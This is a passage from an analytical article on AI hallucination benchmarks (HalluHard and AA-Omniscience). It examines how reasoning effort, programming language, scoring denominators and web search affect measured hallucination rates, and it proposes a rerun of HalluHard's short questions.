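| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 882 | 1,472 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 920 | 1,477 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 734 | 1,184 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 895 | 1,389 | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,073 | 1,454 | 651 |

GPT-5.2's hallucination rate is about 21 points lower with high reasoning effort than with no reasoning, a drop too large to put down to chance. Even if all the claims in each of the 100 conversations were right or wrong together, the margin of error would be about 13 points. The differences between low, medium and high effort are less certain and don't follow a steady trend.

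Opus 4.5 showed no apparent gain as reasoning effort rose above low, but the table has no result for it with reasoning switched off. Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came from going from no reasoning to low effort, so the Opus figures may leave out the step that matters most.

Fan and colleagues attribute the lack of further gains to models writing longer answers when they reason more, with more claims and references and so more opportunities for hallucination. On their project page, they suggest that stronger reasoning can increase the risk. It can increase the number of errors. Opus 4.5 produced about a fifth more hallucinated claims in the sample at high effort than at low, and the real increase may be larger because the team sampled at most five claims per reply. It also produced more supported claims. A longer answer raises the share of claims that are hallucinated only if the additional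 claims are less reliable than the rest.

In coding, longer replies are more likely to fail, because a single invented function fails the whole reply. If each function call had a 2% chance of being invented, a program with 10 calls would fail 18% of the time and one with 20 calls 33% of the time. This could explain an odd feature of the results by programming language, listed below with the hallucination rate without thinking first and the rate with thinking second.

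| Model | Python | R | Scala | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.7 → 34.7 | 47.3 → 40.0 | 63.3 → 41.3 | 62.0 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 → 30.0 | 39.3 → 29.3 | 41.3 → 34.0 | 44.0 → 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7 → 59.7 | 60.0 → 72.0 | 80.0 → 81.3 | 82.7 → 85.3 |

Thinking raised the hallucination rate in Python for all three models. The margins of error are around 10 or 11 points, so each rise could be chance, but all three going the same way hints at a real effect. In the three less common languages, thinking helped both GPT models. The gap between Elixir and Python shrank from 33 points to 14 for GPT-5 and from 21 to 5 for GPT-5.2, partly because the Python rate rose. WikiProfile also found that thinking helped most with rarer facts.

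The results are less encouraging on the research questions, where thinking lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 79.4% to 75.3% and GPT-5's from 91.1% to 87.3%. A model can't work out a paper's findings if it never learned them, so a small gain is roughly what one would expect if the models hadn't stored most of the missing details. But the questions also require precise citations in long answers, so missing knowledge is not the only possible explanation.

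Making the output less random doesn't help either. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate averaged 60.0% at a temperature of zero and 59.6% at a temperature of one.

### What newer models know and what they get wrong

Newer models hallucinated less in HalluHard. The hallucination rate on research questions fell from 87.3% for GPT-5-thinking (released in August 2025) to 75.3% for GPT-5.2-thinking (December 2025), and the rate on legal questions fell from 46.9% to 33.5%. Both rates fell by a similar number of percentage points, but that was a 29% reduction in law and only a 14% reduction in research.

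Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, covers the models of late 2026 in another benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It tests whether models can recall facts in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities without web search, and whether they decline to answer when they can't.

The benchmark has three main measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is

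wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The rate's denominator includes only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures what the model does when it lacks the answer, not how often it lacks one.

Scores have risen fast since the benchmark appeared in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models then scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. According to Artificial Analysis, the highest accuracy was 57% in April 2026, by GPT-5.5, and 67% by September, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By September, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with a net score of 44.

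Version 1.1 followed in October. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. In early November, the leading models on each measure were as follows.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (extra-high effort), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
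| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Carbon and Argon are two versions of Google's Gemini 4. No GPT model was among the top three on any measure in this version.

Memorised questions probably don't explain the high scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on average and had a correlation of 0.991. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have scored higher on them.

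Anthropic's safeguards stop some prompts from reaching its strongest Claude models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that evaluators using Anthropic's API to test Claude Fable 5 could either count a blocked prompt as a failure or send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis marks its scores for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as using a fallback, so another model may have answered some of the questions.

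### How knowing more can raise the rate

A model can improve in every practical sense and still get a higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Suppose an older and a newer model answer the same 100 questions.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong | 30 | 18 |
| Declined | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 43% | 20% |
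| Net score | 10 | 52 |

Whether hallucination appears to be getting better or worse can depend entirely on the denominator. The newer model makes fewer mistakes, but its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 60% because the denominator, the number of questions it can't answer, has fallen faster than the number it gets wrong. On a measure that counts only the claims a model makes, which is closer to HalluHard's main one, its rate would fall by more than half.

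In the September results, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It has about a billion parameters, too few to store much information, and it evidently kept its rate low by declining to answer nearly every question whose answer it hadn't stored.

The same arithmetic recovers some figures for the leading models. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. That is 22 of the 32 questions in every hundred that it didn't get right, or a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, let *c* be the percentage correct. Its hallucination rate is 11% and its net score is 54, so

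*c* − 0.11 × (100 − *c*) = 54,

which gives a *c* of about 59. It answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and either declined the rest or got them partly right.

Fable 5.1 gave a clear right or wrong answer to about 27 more questions in every hundred than Carbon did, with about 9 more right and 17 more wrong. The two models don't know exactly the same things, so this isn't a pure measure of guessing, but it suggests that Fable 5.1 often answers when its chance of being right is about one in three. Under a scoring rule that subtracts a point for each error, such guesses lower the score on average.

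These results are evidence that models don't have to make up answers when they lack the knowledge. Carbon lacked a fully correct answer to about 41% of the questions and gave a wrong one to only about a ninth of those. Argon gave wrong answers in an even smaller share of such cases. But its caution had a drawback, as it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly, judging by a net score no higher than third place. Models of the same generation differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer, and the most knowledgeable one isn't the most careful. These differences look more like a result of how developers train their models than a fixed limit of the technology.

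AA-Omniscience can't show that Gemini 4 avoids the pattern HalluHard found, because the benchmark's questions aren't sorted by obscurity and the published measures don't compare real things with invented ones. Carbon's remaining wrong answers could be concentrated on little-known things. The scoring also has no separate category for a hedged guess, such as a name followed by a warning that it may be wrong, although a reader would treat that differently from a confident error.

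The removal of easy questions fits one part of Fan and colleagues' prediction. As models learn more, facts that used to be obscure to them become familiar, so a test has to use rarer ones to stay difficult. Scores on a benchmark that keeps changing in this way may never approach 100%, even if models become much more reliable on the questions people ordinarily ask.

### The dispute over testing without search

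In July 2026 the researcher Florian Brand said that only results with search are relevant. Maksym Andriushchenko, one of HalluHard's four authors, answered that it costs too much to search for every statement a model makes.

Brand has a good case, since developers train their models to use search and many people use them with it switched on. People don't judge librarians by what they can recite from memory. Testing a model without search also puts it at an unfair disadvantage on obscure facts, such as a painting's dimensions, which a gallery's website may give. For someone choosing a product, the figure with search is usually the right one.

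The cost objection is stronger for long answers than for short ones. The replies that HalluHard's annotators checked contained about 12 claims each. A model that checked every claim as thoroughly as HalluHard's judge can, with five searches and three documents per search, could open as many as 180 documents for a single reply. Fan and colleagues paid about $0.11 for the Google results needed to judge ten replies, or around a tenth of a cent per claim. The rest of the bill came from the language model that read the results. That cost will fall as models get cheaper, but checking will still delay the answer.

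A model could search only when its confidence is low, which is close to what Fan and colleagues recommend. The results without search then matter more, because the model has to pick out its likely errors before it searches. Suppose a model would make 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, and that searching corrects 80% of the wrong claims it is used to check. Checking every claim leaves 20 errors. If the model checks only the 300 claims it is least confident about, and these include 90 of the wrong ones, 28 errors remain. If it is badly calibrated and the 300 include only 40 of the wrong ones, 68 remain.

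HalluHard's short questions suggest why obscure things could be a problem for this strategy. A model that confidently gives the wrong dimensions for "Surface 6" lacks the signal it needs to look them up, which is much the same signal it needs to decline. Training a model to search whenever a question asks for a DOI, a measurement or a date would avoid some of these errors without requiring good calibration, but it would miss obscure claims that arise partway through an explanation.

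Accepting Brand's standard wouldn't invalidate HalluHard's findings. Even with search, about 30% of Opus 4.5's research claims and 53% of GPT-5.2-thinking's failed the check. Those models are about a year old, and later ones may be much better at opening and reading PDFs.

### Repeating the short questions

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 350 short questions on models released in 2026. A rerun would take little effort and would test the claim about obscure subjects far more directly than another set of average scores.

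Each model should answer every question twice, once with search and once without. For real items, the researchers would first have to confirm that the answer is on the public web, since search can't find a measurement that the gallery never posted. They should also record whether the model used search when it was available, which pages it opened and what it answered. These records would distinguish failures to recognise uncertainty, where the model answers wrongly without searching, from reading errors, where it opens the right page and still answers wrongly. A better sense of its own limits might not prevent the reading errors.

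If newer models have only learned more, they will answer more questions about real items correctly without search but still make up answers to most of the rest. If developers have made them less likely to guess, as the Gemini 4 scores suggest is possible, they will give fewer wrong answers about real items, even where they don't give more correct ones. Search should make real items easier to tell from invented ones, because a real painting usually has a page somewhere and an invented one doesn't. A near match, such as a different work with a similar title, might still mislead a model.

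The original questions would need some changes because Fan and colleagues printed several of them in the paper and stated which items were invented. A model trained since February 2026 may have the paper's statement that "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" doesn't exist in its training data, and a model with search could find it. The researchers should replace the published examples and any other items that have become easy to find through the paper or its code. They should also use several hundred questions per group instead of 50, to detect a weakness that has shrunk but not disappeared.
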